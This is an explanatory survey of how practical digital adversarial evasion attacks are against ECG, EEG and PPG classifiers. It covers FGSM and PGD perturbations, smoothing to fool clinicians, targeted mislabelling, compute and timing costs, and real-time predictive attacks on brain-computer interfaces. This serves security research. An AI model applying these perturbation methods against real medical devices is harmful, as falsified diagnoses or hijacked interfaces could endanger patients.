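# How practical are digital evasion attacks on ECG, EEG and other physiological signal classifiers?

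## What is a digital evasion attack on a physiological signal classifier?

A physiological signal, or biosignal, is a measurement of the body over time. The electrocardiogram (ECG), electroencephalogram (EEG) and electromyogram (EMG) record the voltage of the heart, brain and muscles, respectively, while the photoplethysmogram (PPG) uses light to track the pulse. Doctors have long read these recordings by eye. Classifiers now also process many of them. A classifier is a computer model that assigns each recording a label, such as "normal rhythm" or "abnormal rhythm". Many of these classifiers are neural networks, which learn to assign labels from large numbers of labelled examples.

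An evasion attack changes the input to a trained classifier so that it gives a wrong label. The attack is digital when the attacker alters the recorded data without interfering with the body, electrodes or sensor. The change can be too small for a doctor to notice on the trace. Researchers have shown such attacks on ECG classifiers in the laboratory since 2019. Whether anyone could carry one out against a working device or clinic depends on what the attacker would have to know, compute and access.

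### From the electrode to the label

*AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, by Clifford, Liu and colleagues, describes how a hand-held consumer device from AliveCor records a 30-second ECG. AliveCor donated 12,186 recordings to a 2017 competition in automatic diagnosis. The user holds one electrode in each hand, which gives a single "lead", the voltage difference between the left and right arms. That voltage is only about a millivolt at the skin, so the electronics must amplify it. The device then sends the signal to the user's phone as a high-pitched sound, around 19 kilohertz, which the phone's microphone picks up. Software on the phone digitises the sound and recovers the ECG from it. The stored file holds 300 samples a second, with frequencies from 0.5 to 40 hertz and voltages from −5 to 5 millivolts.

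Once digitized, a thirty-second recording at 300 samples a second is a list of 9,000 numbers, and a digital attack edits that list. The phone app uploads each recording automatically, according to PhysioNet, the public archive that hosts the competition data. Some classifiers run on a distant server. *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms* describes a cloud platform that classified recordings from the same competition.

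Before classification, software filters the signal to remove the slow drift that breathing causes and the 50 or 60 hertz hum of the mains supply. The system in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) keeps only 0.5 to 50 hertz, then splits the recording into single heartbeats and normalises each one by rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1. In *ECGadv* (2019), Chen, Huang and colleagues attacked a type of network that instead takes a whole 30-second segment, normalised to an average of zero and a variance of one. An attacker needs a change that survives filtering, unless they can edit the numbers after the filter, just before the classifier.

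The classifier turns the cleaned numbers into one score per label and outputs the label with the highest score. The 2017 competition had four labels: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (AF, a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), any other rhythm, and too noisy to tell.

A human reader may then look at the trace, but human readings are not fully reliable. Eight experts relabelled the 1,129 competition recordings on which the leading algorithms disagreed most, and Clifford and colleagues measured the experts' agreement at 0.245, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those were the hard cases, so the figure understates agreement on ordinary traces. With consumer devices, there may be no human reader. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, consider it impractical for clinicians to analyse so many recordings.

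An EEG chain has many channels instead of one, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes filtering across the scalp as well as over time. The classifier often works on short trials because a typical brain response peaks about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands, so during live use the label becomes a letter on a screen or a movement of a wheelchair before anyone could inspect the trace.

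### What the attacker changes and knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) places evasion at the deployment stage, when the attacker modifies the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the training. A backdoor attack, in which a trigger hidden in the training data later causes a chosen output, needs control at both stages.

The perturbation is the signal that the attacker adds to the original recording. If $x$ is the list of 9,000 numbers and $\delta$ is the perturbation, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if the attacker chose $\delta$ to make the model err and the correct diagnosis is unchanged. If the diagnosis could change, the attack would be trivial, because anyone can make a classifier report AF by feeding it a recording of AF. Chen and colleagues call this a substitution attack. They argue that a system could catch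 it by comparing the new ECG with the same patient's earlier ones, since ECGs differ between people much as fingerprints do. A small perturbation preserves the patient's own pattern. The argument holds only if the system keeps earlier recordings and checks new ones against them.

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier because more outcomes count as success. With four labels, for example, three of them do. Han and colleagues combined the two by pushing AF recordings specifically towards "normal", an error that could leave a patient untreated, and accepting any wrong label for all other recordings. With only two labels, each recording has just one possible wrong label, so the two kinds of attack are the same. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a test framework for EEG seizure detectors, therefore sorts attacks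 by whether they push the detector towards "seizure", towards "no seizure", or towards the opposite of its current output.

Researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the victim model, the one they want to mislead:

- A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate exactly how each input number affects the output. Wu and colleagues give the example of an insider, or of a designer who wants to test the worst case. NIST, too, treats worst-case testing as the main reason to study such attackers.
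- A grey-box attacker knows part of it. For Wu and colleagues that part is some of the training data. NIST's definition is wider and also covers an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or who has data similar to the training set. The term therefore says little until a study lists what its attacker held.
- A black-box attacker knows only what can be learned from outside, typically by sending queries (inputs of the attacker's choosing) and watching the outputs. Someone who buys a commercial BCI and experiments on it fits the description. That person can train a surrogate model on the answers, attack the surrogate, and hope that the result also misleads the original.

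NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. But it lists the ability to alter samples as a separate capability from the ability to send queries. Even an engineer with a full copy of a hospital's classifier cannot mislead it about a patient without some way to change that patient's recording.

### Two ways to compute a perturbation

The basic attacks use the loss function $L$ from training, a number that is large when the model's output $f(x)$ is far from the correct label $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the recording $x$ to increase it. To choose the adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, a list of 9,000 slopes, one per sample, that give how fast the loss would rise if that sample's voltage went up slightly. Backpropagation,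 a standard procedure, computes all of them in one pass.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers, and Han and colleagues write it for ECG as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Each sample moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The method computes one gradient and takes one step. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

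Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x'_i = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x'_{i-1} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x'_{i-1}), y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x'_0 = x.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping operation keeps every sample within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Han and colleagues ran plain PGD with $\epsilon = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and 20 steps. A sample that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after ten steps, and the other ten allow samples to change direction as the gradient changes. *SCAR* (2025) gives 10 microvolts as an example of the usual bound in ECG work, which is 0.2 per cent of the 5 millivolts that the AliveCor file can hold on either side of zero.

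PGD became the standard test because of evidence from images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures and found that it nearly always ended at a similar loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from two small image collections and doesn't prove the same for heart or brain signals, but researchers in the field still use PGD. *RobustSeiz*, from September 2026, uses FGSM and PGD as its two adversarial tests.

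Plain PGD moves every sample of an ECG up or down by a fixed amount, which leaves small square waves that no heart produces. Han and colleagues asked two clinicians to tell originals from altered copies in 100 pairs, and the clinicians picked out plain PGD correctly 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then made the attack average each point of the perturbation with its neighbours and optimised the smoothed result. The clinicians' score dropped to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. *SCAR* argues that cardiologists act as a "Human Firewall" who would see adversarial noise as non-biological jitter. The 95 per cent score supports this for crude attacks, but the 62 per cent score suggests that clinicians, or at least these two, do not do much better than guessing against a more careful attack.

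### Why computed noise differs from ordinary noise

Every real recording contains noise, and developers test their classifiers against it. *TRACE* (2026), which presents an ECG classifier, tests it with random noise, a slow drift that imitates breathing, and blank leads that imitate loose electrodes. A model that copes with all of these may still misclassify a recording after a disturbance of a few microvolts, and a small calculation shows why.

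Suppose a classifier simply multiplies each of the 9,000 samples by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above some threshold means AF. Every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. The attacker adds a perturbation of amplitude 0.1 and matches its sign to the weight at every sample. Each sample then contributes $0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$ to the score, always in the same direction, and the total shift is

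$$9{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.9.$$

Now give the perturbation the same amplitude but random signs. Each sample still contributes 0.0001, but half the time upwards and half the time downwards, and most of it cancels. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of samples:

$$\sqrt{9{,}000} \times 0.0001 \approx 0.01.$$

The computed perturbation and the random noise are equally large at every instant, but the computed perturbation moves the score about 95 times as far. Random noise would need an amplitude of about 9.5 to have the same typical effect. If the patient's score is 0.5 below the threshold, the computed perturbation easily pushes it across, while the random noise would need a fluctuation more than fifty times its usual size. The ratio between the two effects grows with the length of the input, and would be about 55 for a 10-second recording of 3,000 samples.

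Goodfellow and colleagues made the general form of this argument and tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same amplitude lowered the error only to 86.2 per cent, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise therefore did very little to prepare the network for computed noise, and a good score on tests like those in *TRACE* cannot replace a test against an attacker.

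The example leaves out the filter and the fact that neural networks are not linear. If the weights changed sign at every sample, the matching perturbation would oscillate at 150 hertz, and a filter that cuts off at 40 hertz would remove it if applied after the edit. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the line from ordinary images to their adversarial versions and found that it crossed many regions where the network follows different linear rules, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each input. The sum is exact for the toy classifier, but for a real network it explains only how thousands of tiny, coordinated changes can add up. PGD recomputes its gradient at each step because the slopes change along the way.

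### What would make an attack practical

In a typical experiment, one researcher has both the model and the recording on the same computer and has no deadline. An attacker outside this setup would have to meet five requirements, some of which matter more for some attackers than for others. For example, a cardiologist who alters a stored ECG to deceive an insurer can spend a week on it, but someone trying to hijack a brain-computer interface (BCI) doesn't have that much time.

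1. The attacker must compute the perturbation in time, before the classifier produces its label.
2. The attack must be reusable or repeatable. Either one universal perturbation, prepared in advance, misleads the model on many recordings, or the attacker can afford to start afresh with each new one.
3. It must be effective on an unseen model, since few attackers will hold a copy of the classifier they want to mislead.
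4. It must survive defences, which include the ordinary filter and the human reader as well as any training or detection that the developer has added against attacks.
5. It must be deliverable to the digital input. Someone has to change the numbers between the sensor and the classifier. For BCIs, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, map possible points of entry from the device's supply chain and wireless link to the cloud server and the model. A point of entry on a map is still a long way from a working intrusion. A news report on the ECG work of Han and colleagues, Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), relays the researchers' own concession that a hacker would find it difficult to repeat the attack on data from a real device.

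## How well do the attacks work when the attacker has both the model and the recording?

Researchers usually start with this case because it is the easiest for the attacker, and an attack that fails here is unlikely to work under harder conditions. Most such attacks on ECG and EEG networks succeed, often on nearly every recording. However, researchers allowed changes of different sizes and asked the doctors who looked at the results different questions.

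### A smooth change to an ECG

Han and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on 90 per cent of the 8,528 public recordings from the 2017 competition and tested it on the rest. It averaged 88 per cent accuracy on the three heart-rhythm labels. Plain projected gradient descent (PGD) leaves square waves in the recording, which their clinicians spotted easily.

Smoothing the finished perturbation would remove the square edges, but it could also spoil the attack. The perturbation works because each sample moves in the direction that raises the loss, and averaging a sample with neighbours that moved the other way cancels much of the effect. The researchers therefore put the smoothing inside the attack. They take a raw perturbation $\theta$ and add only a smoothed copy of it to the recording:

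$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K(s_i, \sigma_i).$$

Each $K$ is a Gaussian kernel, a set of weights for a moving average over $s_i$ samples. A sample $j$ positions away gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-j^2/2\sigma_i^2)$, so nearer samples count more. The five kernels span 5 to 19 samples, or about 17 to 63 milliseconds. PGD then adjusts $\theta$ for 40 steps, starting from the result of the plain attack. It computes each gradient through the smoothing, so every candidate perturbation is smooth.

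Suppose the raw perturbation jumps from −10 to +10 between two neighbouring samples. The narrowest kernel ($s = 5$, $\sigma = 1$) turns the jump into the sequence −10, −8.9, −4.0, +4.0, +8.9, +10. The wider kernels make the change more gradual.

The smoothed attack changed the label of 74 per cent of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. The other 26 per cent kept their label even though the attacker had both the model and the recording, at least with this limit on amplitude and this number of steps. In the two cases that the researchers plot, one from normal to AF and one from AF to normal, the network gave the wrong label with 100 per cent confidence, so a rule that refers low-confidence recordings to a doctor would have missed both.

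The attacker doesn't need to hit exact values either. Han and colleagues added random noise to a finished adversarial example, smoothed the perturbation again and repeated this 1,000 times for one recording. The noise had a standard deviation of 5, half the amplitude limit, and all 1,000 variants still misled the network. Added noise still gave adversarial examples for 87.6 per cent of the test recordings they had attacked successfully. Small random errors in writing the altered file would therefore probably not ruin an attack, though filtering or compression changes a signal more systematically than random noise does.

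*Nature Medicine* published the study in March 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. In the abstract, Han and colleagues draw a fairly narrow lesson, urging care with ECGs that someone may have altered, particularly where there is an incentive to cause a wrong label.

### Choosing the wrong diagnosis

Chen and colleagues set themselves a harder task, which was to make the network output one particular wrong label. Their victim was a public reconstruction of a 34-layer network, because the developers of the original had released neither the model nor its data. For a target label $t$, the attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

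$$D(\delta) + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, $D$ measures how conspicuous the perturbation is, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is positive as long as some other label outscores the target. Once the target takes the lead it drops to zero, and only the first term still matters.

For $D$, image researchers usually take the overall size of the change. Chen and colleagues argue that this suits pictures better than line traces, since people judge a curve by its shape. They measured smoothness instead, as the variance of the successive differences of the perturbation:

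$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}).$$

A perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 scores badly because the differences between its consecutive samples alternate between −2 and +2. A constant shift or a steady ramp scores zero because its differences are all equal. The attack also keeps the altered recording's mean at zero and its variance at one, so the network's normalisation step cannot undo the change.

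The experiment used 360 recordings each of normal rhythm, AF and other rhythms, plus 220 noisy ones. Each recording was attacked three times, once for each wrong label, giving 3,900 attacks for each version of $D$. When $D$ was the squared size of the change, success ranged from 95 to 100 per cent across the 12 source-target pairs and was lowest for turning "other rhythm" into "normal". With the smoothness measure, only one of the 3,900 attacks failed, from "other rhythm" to AF. With a weighted sum of smoothness and size, every attack succeeded.

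The harder task had the higher success rate, probably more because the attacks followed different rules than because the networks differed. Han and colleagues fixed a maximum amplitude for the perturbation and counted how many recordings changed label within it. Chen and colleagues set no maximum and only penalised conspicuous changes, so the attack could use a larger perturbation on recordings whose label was harder to change. Their result means that nearly every recording can be given any label the attacker wants through some fairly smooth change. Both teams counted only recordings that the network had first classified correctly.

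Newer ECG work does not suggest that ordinary training has solved the problem. *SCAR* (December 2025) reports 4.1 per cent robustness against PGD for a network without special defences. *CPR* (2025), which proposes a defence for ECG classifiers, still calls smooth perturbations like those Han and colleagues introduced a severe threat.

### Same diagnosis, visible change

Han and colleagues showed two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, 250 pairs of original and altered recordings to check that the attack had left the true diagnosis unchanged. On average, the clinicians judged both recordings to belong to the same class in 246.5 pairs (98.6 per cent). The attack's success rate, which is a separate measure, was 74 per cent.

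The two clinicians picked out the smoothed copies 62 per cent of the time on average, so the result does not show that they saw no difference between the two traces. The heart specialist scored 65 per cent and the other clinician 59 per cent, both better than guessing.

Chen and colleagues ran two human tests. In the first, 57 crowd workers without medical training saw an original ECG with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. They chose the smoothness version over the size version in 81 per cent of trials. This shows that the smoothness attack is less conspicuous, but both versions could still look odd to someone with medical training.

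In the second test, three cardiologists labelled 12 originals and 36 altered copies in random order. Each cardiologist gave every altered copy the same label as its original. They noticed the perturbations but thought instrument noise might have caused them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labels stayed the same because the changes were mostly in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists judged rhythm by the intervals between peaks.

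An attack may still succeed after a doctor notices the noise, depending on what the doctor does next. A cardiologist who dismisses the noise as an artefact doesn't necessarily suspect an attack. The attack fails if the cardiologist reads the rhythm correctly and overrules the software, but a little apparent noise may not prevent it if an insurer's software makes the decision and a person only glances at the trace. Neither ECG study tested doctors who saw the network's wrong label beside the trace, as many would in practice. The studies were also too small, with two clinicians in one and three in the other, to show how doctors in general would respond. *SCAR* gives no reader-study figures for its "Human Firewall".

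### White-box attacks on EEG networks

In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) reported what they believed was the first attack of this kind on EEG networks. They added the perturbation between the filtering and the classifier, so the filter couldn't remove it.

FGSM needs the correct label $y$. This is a problem for EEG, though not for a stored ECG, because someone who attacks a BCI during use cannot know which letter or movement the user has in mind. Zhang and Wu replaced $y$ with the model's own prediction, so the attack pushes each trial away from that prediction. This resembles ordinary FGSM when the model is usually right.

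The experiments used three public datasets. In the P300 set, eight people watched flashing images, and the classifier had to detect the brain's response to the image they were waiting for. In the ERN set, which covers 16 people, the classifier had to detect the brain's response to seeing the computer make an error. In the motor imagery set, nine people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. The attacked classifiers were EEGNet, which has about 1,000 parameters, and the larger DeepCNN and ShallowCNN. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, when training and test trials come from the same person.

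| Task | Network | Clean (%) | Random noise (%) | Attack (%) | If every label flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79.2 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 80.5 | 80.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 76.7 | 76.2 | 24.2 | 23.3 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 75.1 | 74.4 | 25.2 | 24.9 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 71.0 | 71.1 | 35.5 | 29.0 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 65.9 | 65.8 | 34.5 | 34.1 |
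| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 67.0 | 65.5 | 15.7 | – |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 53.2 | 52.5 | 26.1 | – |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 75.1 | 72.1 | 17.3 | – |

The last column shows what the accuracy would be if an attack flipped every label, for comparison with the column before it. P300 and ERN have only two labels, so flipping every label would also turn the model's mistakes into correct answers. EEGNet on P300 would then score 100 − 79.2 = 20.8 per cent. The attack left it at 22.0 per cent after a single gradient step, which suggests that nearly every label flipped. The attack on DeepCNN with ERN was the furthest from a complete flip.

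Random noise of the same amplitude had almost no effect, consistent with the toy calculation for ECG. The signal was about ten times as large as the perturbation on P300 and ERN, and nearly twenty times as large on motor imagery.

Two common ways of processing EEG, averaging trials and computing spectrograms, didn't protect the networks. P300 systems often average several trials to bring out the response, and averaging ten trials raised EEGNet's accuracy to about 96 per cent. Accuracy dropped to 4 per cent when Zhang and Wu altered the averaged signal and to 25 per cent when they altered each trial before averaging, so averaging removed some of the perturbation but far from enough. They also tested a motor imagery network that takes a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, and its accuracy fell from 74 to 20 per cent.

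### Tests on EEG decoders in 2026

The attacks still work on the networks that researchers study now, including versions meant for small devices. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested whether compressing a network changes how vulnerable it is. Developers compress networks to save memory and power, either by deleting connections or by rounding the network's numbers to 8-bit integers. Such coarse rounding could plausibly erase the effect of a tiny perturbation.

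Compressing EEGNet did not protect it. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the full model's accuracy on motor imagery fell from 57.4 to 22.8 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four movements. The 8-bit versions fell to about 22.5 per cent, and a version without half its connections to 23.6. ShallowConvNet, a relative of Zhang and Wu's ShallowCNN, lost less accuracy, falling from 57.7 to 42.4 per cent. PGD beat single-step FGSM on EEGNet by less than one percentage point at every amplitude tested, so the extra steps helped the attacker very little.

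Rehman and Shafique then ran the 8-bit networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board that could sit in a portable device. The board gave the same labels as the simulation for 95 to 98 per cent of inputs, clean or altered. This test was closer to a real product than the simulation was, but the researchers supplied the altered inputs themselves and did not have to break into any system.

Decoders that aren't neural networks have the same weakness. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) ran PGD against EEGNet and two older methods that combine the channels statistically and then apply a linear classifier. At a budget of 0.25, EEGNet lost 25.7 percentage points from a clean accuracy of 59.4 per cent, while the older methods lost 33.5 and 24.4 points from similar clean accuracies. At a budget of 1.0, all three were almost always wrong.

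These budgets are hard to compare. Zhang and Wu used 0.05 on the motor imagery data, and Rehman and Shafique did comparable damage to EEGNet with 0.005. Bindra's EEGNet lost only 5.7 points at 0.05. This is probably partly because some studies limit the change to each number, while others limit the total size of the perturbation, which leaves very little for each of thousands of numbers. Differences in how the studies rescale the EEG also matter. A reader therefore can't work out from $\epsilon$ alone how many microvolts an attacker would need.

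An attack's settings can also make a test weaker than it looks. *RobustSeiz* lists PGD limits of up to 1.0 for seizure detectors, but with ten steps of 0.01 each, which move a sample by at most 0.1. Unless the attack starts from a random point, PGD with a limit of 0.5 or 1.0 is therefore no stronger than with a limit of 0.1.

In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) report that FGSM cut EEGNet's accuracy on spectrogram images from 42 to 5 per cent. In the same table, some networks score higher under attack than on clean data, and the accuracy of the researchers' own design rises from 88 to 100 per cent. They attribute this partly to averaging several models, but when an attack raises accuracy, there is usually a mistake in how it was carried out, so the study is weak evidence either way. It also cites SAGA, an attack by Feng and colleagues that reportedly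 cut accuracy by 77 per cent on average after changing only 5 per cent of the data. If that figure is right, an attacker might need to control only a few channels for part of the time.

The evidence is narrow for the number of papers. All four EEG studies with attack figures use motor imagery recordings from the same nine people, and both of the early ECG studies use the AliveCor competition data. All of the studies attack research models rather than commercial classifiers.

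### Which frequencies do the damage?

A perturbation's frequency determines whether it survives filtering. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, tested attacks on ECG rhythm classifiers and EEG seizure detectors using perturbations restricted to chosen frequency bands. Changes between 0 and 5 hertz did the most damage to both. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 hertz, which contains most of the tall spike in each heartbeat, made the ECG models significantly more robust. The seizure models remained highly sensitive to changes in the slowest brain waves, even under strict limits. Rare labels, which in medicine often mark dangerous conditions, were also easier to attack than common ones.

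This helps an attacker who targets ECG, because a filter that keeps 0.5 to 40 hertz, the range in the AliveCor files, lets most of the 0 to 5 hertz band through. The slow changes in that band are also smooth. A developer who removed the band would lose part of the heartbeat too.

The finding does not extend to every EEG classifier. Zhang and Wu found that on the P300 task, perturbations against EEGNet were mainly between 3 and 5 hertz, but those against ShallowCNN were spread almost evenly over all frequencies on the same data. Motor imagery decoders rely on faster rhythms, and the systems in these studies discard everything below about 4 hertz. When Bindra added random noise to separate frequency bands of EEGNet's motor imagery input, strong noise in the high-beta band, a range of fast brain rhythms, did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 32 percentage points. Random noise is a different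 test from a computed perturbation, but the result fits the idea that a classifier is most vulnerable in the frequencies it uses. An attacker would have to identify those frequencies for each task and network.

### Newer models and other signals

Foundation models are large networks trained once on many recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such models for EEG with random noise and missing channels. As the table above shows, such tests are a poor guide to the effect of computed perturbations. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacked EEG foundation models, but its attacker knows only the public part of the system and has to mislead a private model built on top of it, so it tests transferability. There seems to be no published attack on an ECG foundation model.

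There is even less evidence for PPG, the optical pulse signal in smartwatches. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) presents a system that recognises a watch's wearer by their pulse. It acknowledges that someone might craft a perturbation to fool the classifier, but leaves a full test outside its scope. The high success rates on ECG and EEG make a similar weakness in PPG or EMG classifiers plausible, but they do not show how large the perturbation would need to be.

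## What does it cost to compute a perturbation for each recording?

An attacker outside the laboratory can face three constraints. Computing the perturbation takes processor time. If the signal is still arriving, the attacker has to wait until there is enough of it to work on. An attacker without a copy of the model must also query it, which takes time and may cost money or arouse suspicion. The waiting or the queries can make an attack impractical even if the perturbation takes little computation.

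### Processor time

A white-box attack spends most of its processor time computing gradients, so the number of gradients roughly indicates how long it takes. FGSM requires one gradient, while PGD requires one per step. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning* (2025) describes about 40 steps as the usual benchmark for PGD. The optimisation-based attack by Chen and colleagues, which balances fooling the classifier against hiding the perturbation, took hundreds of iterations for each ECG.

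They also measured processor time on a rented Amazon cloud machine, where one iteration with their smoothness measure took 0.05 seconds. The table applies this time per iteration to several attacks, including those of Han and colleagues and of Rehman and Shafique from the white-box tests.

| Attack | Gradients per recording | Time at 0.05 s each |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.05 s |
| PGD on compressed EEG networks (Rehman and Shafique) | 20 | 1 s |
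| PGD, usual benchmark | 40 | 2 s |
| Smoothed ECG attack (Han and colleagues) | 60 | 3 s |
| Optimisation-based ECG attack (Chen and colleagues), assuming 300 iterations | 300 | 15 s |

Only the price per iteration is a measurement, and it comes from a 34-layer ECG network. A small EEG network should take less time.

Chen and colleagues also tried measuring how conspicuous a perturbation is with dynamic time warping, which is much slower than their smoothness measure. Dynamic time warping compares two curves by stretching and squeezing one in time until it lines up with the other. It fills in a table with one cell for every pair of samples, or 9,000 × 9,000 = 81 million cells for two 30-second recordings. Each cell depends on its neighbours, so a graphics processor (GPU) cannot easily work on all of them at once. The smoothness measure needs only one pass through the 9,000 samples. An iteration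 took 12.28 seconds with "soft" dynamic time warping, a version that has usable gradients. At that rate, 300 iterations take about 61 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for smoothness.

Although it took about an hour longer per ECG, the time-warping attack left suspicious spikes in the example that Chen and colleagues plot, and they dropped it from the main experiments. They needed 600 altered ECGs per measure for their test with crowd workers, which would take one machine more than 25 days at 61 minutes each, or two and a half hours at 15 seconds each.

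An attacker who wants to alter one stored ECG needs only one perturbation, not 600, and computing it takes an estimated 15 seconds. Even if that estimate is too low by a factor of ten, for instance because the attacker has to try several balances between effectiveness and disguise, the attack would take under three minutes. Someone with an insurance payment at stake would hardly be deterred even by 61 minutes of computation.

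There seem to be no published timings of an ECG or EEG attack on 2025 or 2026 hardware, but two related papers allow a rough estimate. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), 100 PGD steps against an unusually slow classifier of handwritten digits took 150 seconds on an older GPU, and one classification took 1.5 seconds, so each step took about as long as one classification. *A Novel Data Augmentation Strategy for Robust Deep Learning Classification* (2025) estimates, but does not measure, that its ECG and EEG model needs 1 to 10 milliseconds per classification. If the same ratio holds for that model, 40 PGD steps would take 0.04 to 0.4 seconds and 300 iterations would take 0.3 to 3 seconds.

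### Waiting for the signal

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* that most attacks need the whole recording to compute the perturbation. An attacker has the whole recording when an ECG is stored, but not while a live signal is still arriving. In their example, by the time the attacker has recorded a full voice command and computed the perturbation, the phone has already received the command. They call such attacks non-causal, because the perturbation at the start of the signal depends on later samples.

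Their own experiments were on BCI spellers, which let people type by looking at characters on a screen. In the P300 speller, the rows and columns of a 6 × 6 grid flash one after another, and the brain responds when the flash includes the character the user wants. A flash and the pause after it last 175 milliseconds. Twelve flashes cover all the rows and columns, and the speller repeats the set up to 15 times, so one character takes

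$$0.175 \times 12 \times 15 = 31.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

The classifier classifies each flash separately, using the 600 milliseconds of EEG that follow it. An attacker who wants to fit a perturbation to one of these responses has to wait until the response is over. By then three more flashes have started, and it is too late to change the EEG from the first.

In the other speller, all the characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency, and the EEG picks up the frequency of the character that the user is looking at. Researchers call this response a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). The classifier identifies the character from a single 1.25-second window of EEG.

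Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that non-causal attacks cannot work in real applications is too strong for digital attacks. It holds for an attacker who can only add to samples as they go past, as with a loudspeaker playing noise over a voice command. But malware on the computer that runs the speller might be able to hold back a finished window, alter it and pass it on. The classifier has to wait for the complete window even without an attack, so the user would notice only the extra delay from altering it.

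The delay depends on the attack. At 0.05 seconds per gradient, one FGSM step would add 4 per cent to the 1.25-second window. An optimisation of 300 iterations would add 15 seconds, twelve times the window, and a user would notice a speller that froze for that long after each character. A single step may be enough, though, since it did almost as much damage to EEGNet as 20 steps in Rehman and Shafique's tests. Forcing the speller to output a particular letter could well take more steps than causing an arbitrary error.

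A continuous monitor is harder to attack because its windows usually overlap. Once the classifier has processed a stretch of signal, the attacker cannot revise the perturbation there, although that stretch also counts towards the next decision. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) tests this situation on spoken keywords and human activity recognition. The attacker receives the signal in chunks, runs PGD on only the newest chunk, and leaves it unchanged if no small change would cause an error. Models that used fewer chunks per decision were more robust, probably because each altered chunk affected fewer decisions. None of the tests used ECG or EEG.

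### Predicting the rest of the signal

An attacker who can't hold the signal back has to choose the perturbation before seeing the samples it will go on. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, describe the dilemma. At the start of a signal the attacker can still change everything but knows nothing about it, and at the end the attacker knows everything but has nothing left to change. Their compromise is to keep predicting. The perturbation at time $t$ is

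$$r_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1}),$$

where $g$ is a neural network that the attacker has trained in advance, the $x$ values are the samples so far, and $d$ is the delay for computing and sending the perturbation.

To train $g$, the attacker first runs an ordinary, slow attack on many complete recordings. The network $g$ then learns to predict, from the beginning of each recording, what the slow attack added to the rest. All the slow optimisation happens before the live attack. Gong and colleagues mention an older method that took about an hour for each speech example, whereas $g$ computes each new piece of perturbation in one pass. If samples arrive faster than $g$ can run, it can produce several future values in one pass.

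The method was tested on a voice-command recogniser. Whether it would work on biosignals depends on how well a signal's past predicts its future. A regular heartbeat repeats about once a second, which should help, but atrial fibrillation is irregular by definition. EEG is probably harder still, since the attacker would have to predict ongoing brain activity that has little to do with the task.

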